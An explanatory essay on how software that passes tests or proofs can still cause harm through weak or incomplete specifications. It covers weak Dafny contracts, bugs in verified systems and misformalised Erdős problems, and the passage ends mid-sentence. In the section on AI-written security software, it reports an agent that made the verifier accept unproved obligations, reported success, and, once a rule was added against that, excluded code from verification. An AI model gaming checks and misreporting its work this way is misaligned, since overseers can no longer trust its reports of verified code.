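# Unspecified side effects: how work that passes every test or proof can still do harm

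## What a passed check establishes and what it leaves open

Engineers usually test a program to see whether it works, and they prove a small number of critical programs correct. Either way, they compare the program with conditions that somebody wrote down. A program can meet all of those conditions and still do harm. It may return a useless answer that the conditions allow, or it may return the right answer but delete a file in the process. Deleting the file is a side effect, which is a change that the work causes but that isn't part of the requested result. Many side effects are harmless, such as a new line in a log. When a result or a side effect does damage and no stated test, property or rule excludes it, the damage is an unspecified harm.

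Researchers in requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for, studied this problem long before AI systems wrote code. They use separate terms for several things that people casually call "the spec".

### What people want and what they write down

Intent is what the people who ask for the work want, including what they would object to but did not say. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives a small example of how little of it gets written down. Someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of the 2, or 1, 3, 4, removing both copies. Either result fits the request. Sometimes the people asking have no preference at all. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, an article from the software verification company Galois, the author recalls asking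 clients whether a system should allow some behaviour and hearing that they had never thought about that situation.

A requirement is a stated condition on the world that the work should bring about or maintain. A specification is a checkable statement of how the program must behave, written as tests or a formal property. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) illustrates the difference with a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, and it wants everyone who has paid to be able to enter. The control software cannot act on either requirement directly, because it receives a signal when a coin drops or a visitor pushes the barrier, but not when a visitor gets through. So the developers have to write the specification in terms of coins, pushes and the lock, then argue from facts about how turnstiles move that meeting it is enough to meet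 the requirements.

Even in a case this small, the requirements need careful wording. Jackson and Zave require only that entries never exceed payments, because a strict rule of one coin, then one entry, would annoy a teacher paying for a whole class. They also require only that the machine itself not prevent a paying visitor from entering, since no software can guarantee entry when a queue or a police cordon may block the way.

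A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares its behavior with the specification. A proof is a mathematical argument, usually checked by a computer, that the program meets the specification on every permitted input. Tests cover far less, since there are more than 10⁹⁶ possible lists of just ten 32-bit integers and a test suite can try only a tiny fraction of them. But both tests and proofs check whether the program meets its specification, which engineers call verification. Validation is the separate question of whether the specification describes what people wanted.

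Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, divides verification and validation into two questions each. Verification means checking whether the program, running on a particular computer, satisfies its specification, and whether the specification satisfies the requirement, given certain facts about the world. Validation means checking whether the engineers found all the relevant requirements and whether they found all the relevant facts. A machine could in principle answer both verification questions if people wrote everything down precisely enough. Validation always depends on somebody's judgement of the real world, and Easterbrook points out that two people may judge it differently.

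### A sorting program that passes

Suppose the entire specification for a program that sorts a list of whole numbers is that the output is in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. It passes every test of this property, and a proof that it meets the specification takes a couple of lines.

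The same mistake appears in *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay in favour of stricter checks on AI-written code. Its sample test for sorting feeds in random lists and checks only that each number in the result is no larger than the next. The always-empty program would pass this test but fail the two ordinary tests printed just above it, which compare the whole result with a known answer (1, 3, 2 must come back as 1, 2, 3). The random test covers thousands of inputs rather than two, but it checks less about each result.

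Experts also miss gaps like this in specifications. Lahiri describes a specification that the language model GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. It required every element in the result to appear in both lists, and none to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automated check then found that the empty list satisfies it, because no clause required the result to include the common elements.

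For sorting, the repair is a second clause: the output contains exactly the input's elements, each as many times as it occurs in the input. With *a* for the input and *b* for the output, the full specification is

- *b*ᵢ ≤ *b*ᵢ₊₁ for every neighbouring pair in *b*;
- for every number *v*, *v* occurs in *b* exactly as often as in *a*.

The original specification was weak because it accepted two programs that give different results on the same input. The repaired one fully determines the result, because any finite collection of whole numbers has only one ascending arrangement.

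The sorting program could run for a year before it returns, delete a file, or copy the list to a stranger's server. Its output would still be ascending and complete, so a proof of the two clauses would still succeed. Both clauses are postconditions, or guarantees about the result, and the result doesn't include the running time, the disk, or the network. A careful engineer could add a time limit and a rule about files. A blanket rule against changing anything else would cover more, but only the kinds of change that the checking tool can represent. Each addition comes from someone who thought of a way that correct sorting could still go wrong.

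### From the machine to the world

Sorting is unusual in that the whole result sits inside the computer. Most software exists for the sake of something outside it, and then a further step separates a correct program from a good outcome. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson made that step explicit in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), a paper which, as Zave sums it up, treats the environment as the only thing that matters when it comes to requirements. Their relation is

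W, S ⊢ R

where R is the requirement, S is the specification and W stands for the domain assumptions, the beliefs about the world that people need in order to get from S to R. The sign ⊢ means that what stands on its right follows logically from what stands on its left. Letters vary: *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) has K for the assumptions and *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) has D. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a set of course definitions taken from the 1997 paper, marks the difference between the parts by grammatical mood. Requirements and specifications express wishes. Domain assumptions are statements of fact, true or false whatever the programmers do.

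An invented lift door shows the relation at work.

- R: the closing door strikes nobody.
- S: the door reverses whenever something breaks a light beam across the doorway.
- W: whoever is in the doorway breaks the beam.

Suppose a passenger steps into the doorway while the door is closing. The passenger breaks the beam (by W), so the door reverses (by S) and does not strike the passenger, and R holds. This argument is convincing but incomplete, because the door misses the passenger only if it reverses soon enough. That depends on the door's speed and the passenger's distance from it, so W must cover both. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023), a set of course slides from Waterloo, includes among the facts about its own lift that the doors take 2,250 milliseconds to close. The slides also work through a traffic light that never shows green in two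 crossing directions. To conclude that cars will not collide, one must assume that drivers obey the light and that their brakes work, and even then, according to the slides, the proof holds only "in a hand-wavy way".

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines a specification as giving the implementer enough information to build the machine without any further knowledge of its environment. This is convenient for the programmer of the lift door, who never needs to think about passengers, but it also means that even a flawless check of the programmer's work does not cover them.

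Even if the argument from W and S to R is sound, harm can still enter in three places.

R may miss part of the intent. Smoke on a landing breaks the beam just as a passenger does. The door starts to close, reverses, starts again, and the lift stays on the burning floor with people inside. The door has struck nobody, the program has followed S exactly, and W is still true. (A door that never closes at all would satisfy R too; it is the lift's version of the empty list.)

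W may be false. For example, a toddler shorter than the height of the beam can stand in the doorway without interrupting it, and the door closes on the child. According to Easterbrook, a false assumption about when an aircraft's wheels turn was a major factor in a fatal accident at Warsaw in 1993.

Or the program may not satisfy S. For example, a programming error could make it ignore the beam during the last half-second of closing, when none of the tests included a passenger arriving that late.

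A proof that the program meets S rules out the programming error, provided that the compiler, the hardware and the proof checker work as assumed. It does not rule out the harm to the toddler or to the passengers in the fire. A proof of W, S ⊢ R would expose a gap in the reasoning, such as the missing assumption about the door's speed, but it would take W and R as given. Easterbrook observes that people usually do the reasoning from W and S to R by hand, if they do it at all.

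How much this matters in practice depends on where the errors are. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM by advocates of formal methods, claims that errors occur in specifications at least as often as in code, though it offers no count. *The Specification Spectrum* makes the compatible point that proof moves the burden of being precise from the program to the specification. However, Galois repeats a saying of the trade that writing the specification uncovers most of the bugs. If that is even roughly right, preparing a proof does some of the validation that the proof itself cannot do. This benefit comes from people having to think about what they want, so a specification that nobody thinks hard about doesn't bring it.

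### Harms that someone could have listed

An unspecified harm may or may not have been foreseeable. It was foreseeable if someone with the knowledge available at the time could have listed it when asked the right question, and unforeseeable if it depended on facts that nobody had yet.

*From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde's review of Jackson's work, gives a good example of a foreseeable harm. A car's software releases the handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to pull away. On a hot day the air conditioner starts, the engine speeds up, and the brake is released even though nobody intends to drive. An engineer could find this problem by writing down the assumption, negating it, and asking what else could make the engine speed up. Anyone who works on car air conditioning could answer, but someone who works on brakes might not, since the two subjects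 seem, as van Lamsweerde admits, totally unrelated. So a company can have the knowledge to foresee a harm even when nobody writing the specification does.

A longer list is not always better, because one can break almost any assumption with enough imagination. Easterbrook imagines mice that stow away in an aircraft's wheel compartment and exercise on the wheels, which would defeat software that takes turning wheels as a sign that the aircraft is on the runway. The analyst has to judge which failures are likely and serious enough to guard against, and Easterbrook holds that the risk from missed requirements never reaches zero. Godfrey and colleagues make such a judgement about their traffic light. They ignore power cuts where these are rare, but where they are common they would add a battery so that the light flashes red in every direction. If a power cut disables a light that was left without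 a battery for this reason, somebody foresaw the harm and decided to accept it.

As an example of an unforeseeable cause, imagine a coat fabric, invented ten years after the lift, that lets the beam pass straight through. No engineer could have predicted that fabric. But anyone who negated W would have written "a person is in the doorway and the beam is unbroken", and a pressure-sensitive edge on the door would have protected the wearer. People can guard against a class of failures without foreseeing the particular cause, so more harms are preventable than their strange causes suggest.

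Gaps in R are harder to find this way than false assumptions that somebody has written down, because a missing requirement leaves no sentence for others to question. If R, S and W for the lift are negated in turn, none of the negated statements describes a fire, so somebody has to think of that possibility without being prompted by them.

Foreseeability also changes with time and place. Easterbrook describes a password-controlled door that works well in an office but fails with the same software in a care home, where residents share their passwords because they cannot remember them. *From Failure to Alignment* applies the point to machine-learning systems, whose domain assumptions may change after the specification is complete. A check passed under the old assumptions is then evidence only about the conditions that held at the time.

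This matters for AI oversight because AI systems now produce more than people can read. Lahiri observes that they write code faster than humans can review it, and that some developers accept the code with little or no review. People then have to base their trust on checked outcomes, on someone's understanding of the reasoning behind the work, or on both. Lahiri favours checking, and argues that once human review disappears, formal specifications are the only method that scales. But Lahiri also insists that only the user can say whether a specification is right. People therefore have to read specifications instead of code, and although specifications are often shorter, readers have to notice what is missing from them. Someone who understood why the program works as it does might notice more, though how much more is disputed.

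## Proofs of specifications that say too little

The sorting program that always returns an empty list is an invented example, but researchers have found the same gap in real programs that a verifier had accepted. The gap is easiest to see in a contract, which is how programmers usually write a specification for a verifier. Besides its postcondition, a contract has a precondition, which is what the program may assume about its input.

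### What a proof against a contract needs

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes the contract above the code, and Dafny builds a formula describing an input that meets the precondition but leads to a result that breaks the postcondition. Dafny gives this formula to a solver, a program for deciding whether a formula can ever be true. If the solver shows that no such input exists, Dafny accepts the program.

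Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, give an example from VeriEquivBench, a benchmark of programming puzzles translated into Dafny. A ladder has rungs at certain heights, and a climber can step up by no more than a certain distance. The program works out how many rungs somebody must add before the climber can get from the floor to the top. The precondition requires at least one rung, a step of at least 1, and heights that are positive and keep increasing. The entire postcondition is

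result ≥ 0

The program correctly adds up the missing rungs, going up the ladder gap by gap. But the proof only shows that the count is never below zero, which is true because the count starts at zero and the program only adds to it. The proof doesn't depend on counting the rungs correctly. Replacing the whole program with "return 0" would make the proof shorter, since it would only have to show that 0 ≥ 0.

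For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a climber who can step up by 1, the original program returns 462 and the replacement returns 0. The climber could not climb a ladder built from the second answer, yet Dafny accepts both programs.

### Weak and strong specifications

Silva and colleagues define this gap precisely. Write Q(x, y) for the statement that output y meets the postcondition for input x. The set of outputs that the contract allows for x is then

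A(x) = { y : Q(x, y) }

A specification is strong if A(x) has exactly one member for every permitted input x, and weak if A(x) has more than one member for at least one permitted input. For the ladder with one rung at 463, A(x) contains 462, but also every other non-negative whole number. For the sorting contract with both clauses, A(x) always has one member, the sorted list.

No program can meet the contract if A(x) is empty for some permitted input. If the precondition permits no input at all, every program meets the contract, because there is nothing to check. Logicians call such a claim vacuous, and an example from Amazon's code appears below.

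An output here means the returned value plus any memory the contract lets the program modify. It doesn't include running time, so even a strong contract leaves that open, as the repaired sorting contract did. The definition also assumes that a program always gives the same result for the same input, which excludes programs that make random choices.

A weak contract is sometimes appropriate. If someone asks for the position of any 7 in a list, the position of each 7 is a right answer, and a contract that allowed only one of them would be too strict. Silva and colleagues therefore limit their claim to tasks with a single right answer, where a weak contract must have missed part of the intent. The ladder puzzle is such a task because its answer is a minimum.

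The researchers can prove that a contract is strong because of how Dafny checks calls. When one Dafny program calls another, the verifier uses only the called program's contract, not its code. To check the ladder method's contract, for example, they write a short program that calls the method twice with the same input, and they try to prove that the two results are equal. The proof can succeed only if the contract alone forces the results to be equal, so a successful proof shows that A(x) has at most one member. A(x) also has at least one member, because Dafny has already verified the original program.

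The same rule gives larger verified systems some protection. A program that calls the ladder method can rely only on the count being non-negative. If it needs the true minimum, its own proof will fail, and the programmer will look for the reason. But the contract at the outer edge of a system has no verified caller to reveal that it is too weak, and neither does the contract of a standalone benchmark exercise.

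### Searching for a wrong program that verifies

To prove that a contract is weak, one needs a second program that also meets it and an input on which the two programs disagree. The search for such programs uses an idea from mutation testing, in which engineers plant small errors in a program to see whether their tests catch them. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applies this idea to contracts. The tool changes the code, leaves the contract as it is, and runs the Dafny verifier again. It might swap a plus for a minus, delete a statement, or replace a condition with "true". If Dafny rejects the altered program, or mutant, the contract rules out that error. If Dafny accepts it, the contract may be too loose.

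The tool made 118,458 mutants from 794 Dafny programs, and 30,459 of the mutants survived. Survival is only a hint of a gap in the specification, because many small changes don't change what a program does. The researchers examined 284 survivors from 24 files by hand, which took one person eight hours. They found that 157 behaved exactly like the original and 77 pointed to a real gap, but they could not decide about the other 50.

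Those 77 mutants came from just five weak contracts. One was for a method that inserts a value into a search tree, a structure that keeps values in order. The contract required the result to be a valid search tree but not to contain the new value, so a method that returns the old tree unchanged would pass. Three others concerned lists and accepted an empty result, the same gap that Lahiri described in GPT-4's contract for common elements.

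DafnyCert runs the original program and each surviving mutant on up to 200 permitted inputs and compares the results. When the results differ, it writes the mutant and the input to a file that serves as a certificate of weakness. Anyone can check the certificate by running Dafny on the file, without trusting the search that produced it.

Silva and colleagues also added cruder mutations to the list. One replaces the whole program with one that returns a default value, such as 0 or an empty list. In a random sample of 491 VeriEquivBench methods, this mutation alone exposed 69% of the weak contracts, meaning that those contracts would accept a program that does none of the intended work.

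An unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a contract is strong. The automatic search missed 268 contracts that later turned out to be weak, in 107 cases because it never generated an input that the precondition permits. Checking how much of the program the proof uses is not enough either. The tool ProofPulse classifies a contract as strong if the proof uses every line of code, but its verdicts correlate with the certified ones at only 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

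### How often the benchmark contracts were weak

Silva and colleagues obtained certificates for all 3,910 methods in their collection, of which 587 had strong contracts and 3,323 had weak ones. DafnyCert produced 3,570 of the certificates without help, the researchers wrote four by hand, and an AI coding agent wrote the other 336. The researchers did not need to trust the agent, because its certificates had to pass the same checks as the others.

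The 85% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many contracts are weak in general. VeriEquivBench supplied 3,692 of the methods and used a language model to write one strong and one weak specification for each puzzle, so many of the contracts were weak on purpose. Silva and colleagues also had to leave out 2,612 methods that Dafny could not verify. This probably skewed the remaining sample towards weak contracts, because a vague contract is easier to verify than an exact one.

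Among the VeriEquivBench files that contain a single method, 359 were labelled "strong", but 252 of these (70.2%) had weak contracts, including the ladder contract. The label records only which step of the process produced the contract, and nobody had judged whether the contract was strong.

People did judge the contracts in Dafny-Synthesis, the other benchmark, which supplied 218 methods. Annotators rated about 185 of them strong (calculated from the published counts), but 19 of those, roughly one in ten, were weak. That rate is a better guide to what careful readers miss. But the methods are short exercises that a person can read at a glance, and Silva and colleagues stress that their collection is not industrial code. The figures show that weak contracts can look complete, but not how common such contracts are in deployed systems.

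### Strong and still wrong

In one Dafny-Synthesis disagreement, the annotators had labelled a contract weak, but DafnyCert's method proved that it allowed exactly one result for each input. The proof was correct, but when the researchers read the task description, they found that this result was not what the task asked for, so the annotators had been right to reject the contract.

A strong contract fully determines the result, but that result can still be wrong. A contract that required the ladder method to return 0 would be perfectly strong, and "return 0" would meet it. A sorting contract in which somebody typed ≥ instead of ≤ would also be perfectly strong, and every program that met it would sort backwards.

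Mutation cannot find an error like this, because the verifier rejects every program that behaves differently, including the correct one. The evidence has to come from outside the contract, such as from a case with a known answer or a person who knows what the result should be. Strong contracts are often right. Silva and colleagues drew ten VeriEquivBench contracts that were labeled "weak" but were provably strong. Two of the researchers independently compared each contract with its task and agreed that all ten matched. But ten is a small sample, and the tasks were puzzles with clear descriptions.

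### Gaps in verified systems

The evidence from larger systems is individual cases, not rates. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and three colleagues examined three such systems. They found 16 faults, by Amaral and colleagues' count, and some of these came from incorrect or incomplete specifications.

One of the three was IronFleet, in which several computers keep identical copies of some data by carrying out the same requests. On an unreliable network, a client that gets no reply sends its request again, so the system has to recognise repeats. Otherwise a request to withdraw £100 might take £200 out of an account. IronFleet's code checked for repeats, but its specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once. Silva and colleagues recount that Fonseca's team disabled this check with a small patch, and the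 broken system still passed verification.

Besides the IronFleet case, Silva and colleagues cite IronSpec, a 2024 project that found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems. Each bug would have let an incorrect program pass verification.

The IronFleet gap did no damage while the original code stayed in place, because the programmers had implemented the missing behaviour without specifying it. But if a later programmer had removed the code for repeats as an unnecessary complication, the verifier would have given no warning. The risk is greater when an AI system writes a program from the specification alone, because it may never see the old code that meets the unwritten requirement.

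A second case is Amazon's aws-c-common, a library of basic data structures that several of the company's security libraries build on. Its engineers wrote a short proof program for each function they wanted to verify, and a tool called CBMC checked these programs for every input up to a certain size. Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year adapting all 169 proof programs to another verifier (*Verifying Verified Code*, 2021). They reported no new bugs in the library itself, though they list one helper function that breaks a rule of the C language and might misbehave. They did find several errors in the specifications, some of which had been there for at least two years.

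One proof, for a function that swaps two entries in a queue, was vacuous. It was supposed to compare the queue before and after the swap, but only if a certain condition was true, and somebody had mistakenly written "and" instead of "or" in that condition. Its two halves could never both be true, so the comparison never ran and could never fail.

Priya and colleagues found this with vacuity detection, an automatic check that every assertion in a proof can be reached. CBMC's coverage report had also shown that the comparison did not run, but nobody seems to have acted on it. This is understandable, because such reports list every line that did not run, including many harmless ones, and no clear rule separates a pass from a fail. DafnyCert similarly adds the claim "false" at the end of a proof of strength. If Dafny can prove that claim, the assumptions contradict each other and the certificate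 is worthless.

Another mistake was in the proof for the library's multiplication function, which multiplies two numbers and reports an error if the product is too large to store. The proof should have checked that the product really was too large whenever the function reported an error, but it checked whether the *sum* was too large instead. Nobody noticed because the engineers had saved computing time by letting the first number be only zero or the largest possible value, and the wrong check happens to succeed for both. When Priya and colleagues lifted this restriction, their verifier soon produced a counterexample.

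Amazon's repair arguably introduced another gap. The new proof checks the function's overflow result against CBMC's built-in overflow test. But preparing the library for CBMC replaces its multiplication code with a version that calls the same test. The proof therefore compares CBMC's test with itself and, as Priya and colleagues point out, checks none of the code that customers run.

The most consequential error was a weak definition of a valid buffer, a stretch of memory with a capacity and a current length. The definition checked that memory existed for the buffer's current contents, when it should have checked for the full capacity. An empty buffer with a stated capacity of a hundred bytes could therefore count as valid even if it had no memory at all. The unit tests used the same definition and never failed, because every correct buffer also meets the weaker condition. After Priya and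 colleagues reported the error, Amazon reviewed its other CBMC proofs and fixed numerous related problems.

### Security software written by AI agents

In those cases, people wrote the specifications and had time to think about them. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote the code, the contracts and the proof annotations. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and later Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They built cryptographic libraries and network protocols in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. A verifier called GNATprove checked each attempt and returned its error messages to the agent. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs.

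GNATprove established 49,280 proof obligations, the statements that a verifier must prove, such as that a position in an array lies within its bounds. (About 5,000 of these belong to one component that a person had written.) That total doesn't measure how much the contracts required. For a few components, including the AES cipher, GNATprove proved that the code computes the right function. For every network protocol and all the newer cryptography designed to resist quantum computers, it proved only that the program has no run-time errors, such as an overflow or a read outside an array. This is a very weak specification because any program without such errors satisfies it, whatever the program computes.

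Two faults got through this gap. The first was in SSH, the protocol that people use to log in to remote computers. Both sides derive their encryption keys by hashing four items in a fixed order. With K for the shared secret, H for a hash of the opening exchange and X for a further input, the standard requires

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session id)

The agent's code put X before H, but GNATprove still proved every obligation. The opening handshake with another computer also worked, because that stage uses H but not the keys derived from it. Then the first encrypted packet came out wrong. Philipp's team saw this because they were testing against OpenSSH, a widely used program that other people had written. If they had connected the agent's program to a second copy of itself, both copies would have derived the same wrong keys and communicated without error.

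The second fault was in the agent's code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that comes in several sizes. The encoder always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. The proof succeeded, and the code passed the official tests for that size, which compare its output with published answers. Only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the error.

Philipp presents the encoder as a case of a correct proof of a wrong specification. The paper's table suggests a simpler explanation, because it lists FrodoKEM among the components for which GNATprove proved only the absence of run-time errors. So no description of the encoding had been proved, not even a wrong one. A fuller contract might have caught the fault, but only if it came from a correct reading of the standard. An agent that believed two bits were always right could have written that belief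 into the contract as well, and the faulty code would then have been proved to meet a strong but wrong contract. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications that a verifier can use directly, so that the proof would not depend on an agent's reading of the standard.

While working on another encryption scheme, ML-KEM, the agent could not get some obligations to pass. It marked them with an instruction that makes the verifier accept a statement without proof, and then reported success. This fault involved no misunderstanding of the standard. A human reviewer noticed it, and Philipp added a rule against it to the agent's instructions. The agent stopped marking statements this way, but then excluded whole sections of code from verification in many places. A blanket ban on such exclusions would not work, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections,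 has to be excluded. Enforcing the rule therefore depends on written instructions and on somebody reading the code. DafnyCert's checker can be stricter and reject any proof of strength that contains an unproved assumption, because such a proof never legitimately needs one.

Philipp estimates that FrodoKEM took about six hours of supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative only. If proofs do come to require this little human time, most of the remaining human work will be checking contracts against standards.

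### Theorems that answer a different question

Mathematicians who use proof checkers run into the same problem. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, the statement of a theorem corresponds to the contract and the proof corresponds to the program. Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement exactly as written. But somebody first has to translate the question from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, as contributors to Formal Conjectures, a public collection of open problems, have done for many questions. If the translation leaves out a condition, Lean will accept a proof of the statement without that condition.

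The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which have become a popular target for AI systems. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved a version of problem 124 that lacked one of the intended hypotheses. The solution to problem 480 depended on an error in the formalisation. Both proofs were valid for the problems as stated.

A larger study gives some idea of how often this happens, though it used proofs in ordinary language instead of Lean. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a Google DeepMind research agent called Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. The agent's own checking step reduced the output to 212 candidate answers. Mathematicians graded these and set aside 12 as ambiguous. The grades for the other 200 were as follows.

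| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but for a question Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Only 13 of the 63 technically correct answers addressed the question Erdős meant to ask. A perfect proof checker would have removed the 137 flawed answers but kept all 63.

The 50 mismatches arose most often because a technical term had more than one accepted meaning and nobody had given Aletheia the database's definitions, which a mathematician could have looked up on the site. In other cases the website, or Erdős himself, had left something out and made the problem too easy. So the study doesn't measure how many published statements are wrong, but it does show how often a capable system will solve the wrong problem correctly when people leave part of the intended meaning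 unwritten.

Sometimes the proof revealed the mismatch. Feng and colleagues write that the flaw in problem 124 was relatively obvious because the solution followed trivially from known results. When a few lines settle a question that has been open for decades, a mathematician suspects that something is wrong with the question. Many of the 50 misdirected answers were similarly trivial, which a reader can find suspicious without special knowledge of the problem.

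But Feng and colleagues add that the misreadings did not always lead to trivial answers, and in problem 75 the flaw was harder to see. The problem concerns networks of points in which linked points must have different colours. Erdős asked whether a network can need uncountably many colours even though every large finite part of it contains a big group of points with no links between them. Feng and colleagues consider this version non-trivial. Aletheia answered it correctly by directly applying a theorem that another mathematician had published in 2020, and another Google model then answered a stronger version. The team learned that this was not the intended question only when they consulted outside experts. The database had faithfully copied the flawed version from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated his own problem, although he had stated it correctly in two others.

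The stronger version of the question left out an intended limit on the number of points in the network, and the proof builds a network that exceeds it. Anyone reading the proof can see the network's size, but a reader who did not already know what Erdős wanted would have had no reason to object to it. The experts recognised the problem because they knew the question from elsewhere.

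## Effects and assumptions outside the specification

Someone who knows the right answer can fix a contract that allows wrong ones. Other omissions are harder to notice because they don't concern the answer. Even when the contract specifies the result perfectly, the program can still change something the contract doesn't mention, run out of memory, or leak a secret. It can also depend on faulty code that nobody verified, or on a false assumption about the world outside the computer.

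### What else changes

In 1969 the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove, from written premises, that a person who looks up someone's telephone number and dials it will end up talking to them. The proof failed because the premises did not imply that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person was still at home. Nobody giving instructions to a human would mention either point, but McCarthy and Hayes had to add both as assumptions.

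The number of such assumptions grows quickly. With *n* actions and *m* facts that could change, a full description might need *m* × *n* statements that a particular action does not change a particular fact. For 50 actions and 200 facts, that is 10,000 statements. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem. A frame condition specifies what an operation may change, and therefore what it must leave unchanged.

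The obvious remedy is a general rule that a fact stays true unless something implies that it has changed. Raymond Reiter proposed such a rule in 1980. Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that it remained untested and suspect for years, until progress in logic programming and solvers vindicated it.

Programmers have the same difficulty with contracts. A postcondition describes what a procedure must change, but the writer also has to specify that nothing else changes. *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) showed that contracts become long and awkward when the writer lists everything that stays the same, especially when one contract extends another.

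The phrase "and nothing else changes" is shorter, but its meaning is unclear. Suppose a contract for a bank withdrawal says that the account's balance falls by £50 and nothing else changes. The bank's total deposits also fall by £50, so on a literal reading no program can meet the contract. The writer has to decide which quantities are basic and which follow from them. If a contract instead requires two accounts to end up with equal balances, the program could take money out of one or put money into the other, and the phrase doesn't settle which. And if the bank later introduces an account that charges a fee for each withdrawal, the withdrawal contract forbids the fee.

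Borgida and colleagues have the specification writer list, for each fact, the procedures that could change it. For example, a bank balance changes only through a deposit, a withdrawal or a transfer. These lists are much shorter than a list of everything each procedure leaves unchanged. Compiling them can also remind the writer of something they left out, such as interest.

Verification tools now handle frame conditions well for memory. In Dafny, a "modifies" clause names the existing objects that a method may change, and the verifier rejects a method that writes to any other. Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, has a frame rule for the same purpose:

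from {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

{P} C {Q} means that if P holds before the code C runs, then C causes no memory fault, and Q holds if C finishes. The star means that the two conditions describe separate parts of memory. R must not mention any variable that C assigns to. Suppose P describes a list that C sorts and R describes a million customer records stored elsewhere. An engineer can prove the sorting code correct without mentioning customers, and the rule guarantees that the code leaves their records intact. This works because a proof of {P} C {Q} has to account for every piece of existing memory that C touches.

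But neither method covers what happens outside the memory it describes. When a program sends a payment order, it copies bytes into memory that the network hardware reads. Under a "modifies" clause, an order for £50 and an order for £5,000 count as the same change. An engineer can extend the model, say by adding a record of every message sent, and then prove that no order exceeds £50. The model still doesn't describe what the bank does with the order, or a tenant whose rent goes unpaid because the money went elsewhere. Someone would have to add those facts as domain assumptions, which could be wrong.

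A frame condition can be wrong even inside the machine. CompCert is a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation from source code to processor instructions preserves the program's behaviour. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) looked for places where errors could still enter. Some instructions in CompCert's model stand for several real ones, which need registers (the processor's small storage slots) for intermediate values. The model therefore lists the registers that each such instruction overwrites, but on three families of processor some of the lists were incomplete.

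These errors apparently never produced a wrong program, because CompCert didn't keep lasting data in the affected registers. But one of those registers holds the address the processor returns to when a function ends, and Monniaux and Boulmé describe a common optimisation that would have relied on that address staying intact. An engineer could have added this optimisation with a complete correctness proof, and CompCert would then have generated wrong code.

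### Time, memory and secrets

As with the sorting program, a contract that specifies only the result does not limit running time or memory use. An engineer can add such limits to the contract by including a counter that goes up at every step and requiring its final value to stay below a set number. This limits steps in the model rather than seconds on a real machine, but it is an ordinary condition that each run either meets or breaks.

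Secrecy is different, as Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain. They call the sequence of states in one run a trace. Many conditions pick out a set P of acceptable traces, and a system whose possible traces form the set T meets the condition if

T ⊆ P

One can check the rule "never write to the network after reading a file" on each run of a program separately. But a program that holds a secret number ending in 7 and prints 7 may or may not be leaking information. It leaks if it always prints the secret's last digit, but not if it prints 7 whatever the secret is. The run looks the same in either case, so to judge the program one has to know what it would have printed if the secret had been different.

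A secrecy condition therefore has to compare runs. One version, called observational determinism, is

for all traces *t* and *t*′ in T, if *t* and *t*′ start out looking the same to an outsider, they continue to look the same

The secrets in the two runs may differ, but the outsider must not be able to tell. Clarkson and Schneider use the term "hyperproperty" for a condition on the whole set T, such as secrecy. A limit on the average response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

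A program can violate a hyperproperty that its design satisfies, even if the programmer only chose among options the design left open. Programmers normally regard such choices as safe, and they do preserve any condition on single traces that every behaviour of the design meets. Clarkson and Schneider describe a design that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It meets the policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret, because they are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. If the programmer chooses to output the secret bit every time, the program does only what the design allows but reveals the secret.

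Engineers can still prove many such conditions by reasoning about two copies of a program side by side, much as the DafnyCert proofs compared two calls with the same input. Such a proof covers only leaks through what the outsider can see in the model. Clarkson and Schneider discuss one definition that, by design, excludes leaks through whether a program finishes. If the model includes the output but no clock, a proof of secrecy doesn't cover leaks through timing.

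Cryptographic code can leak its key in exactly this way while returning the right answer every time. Some encryption schemes compute

*m*ᵈ mod *N*

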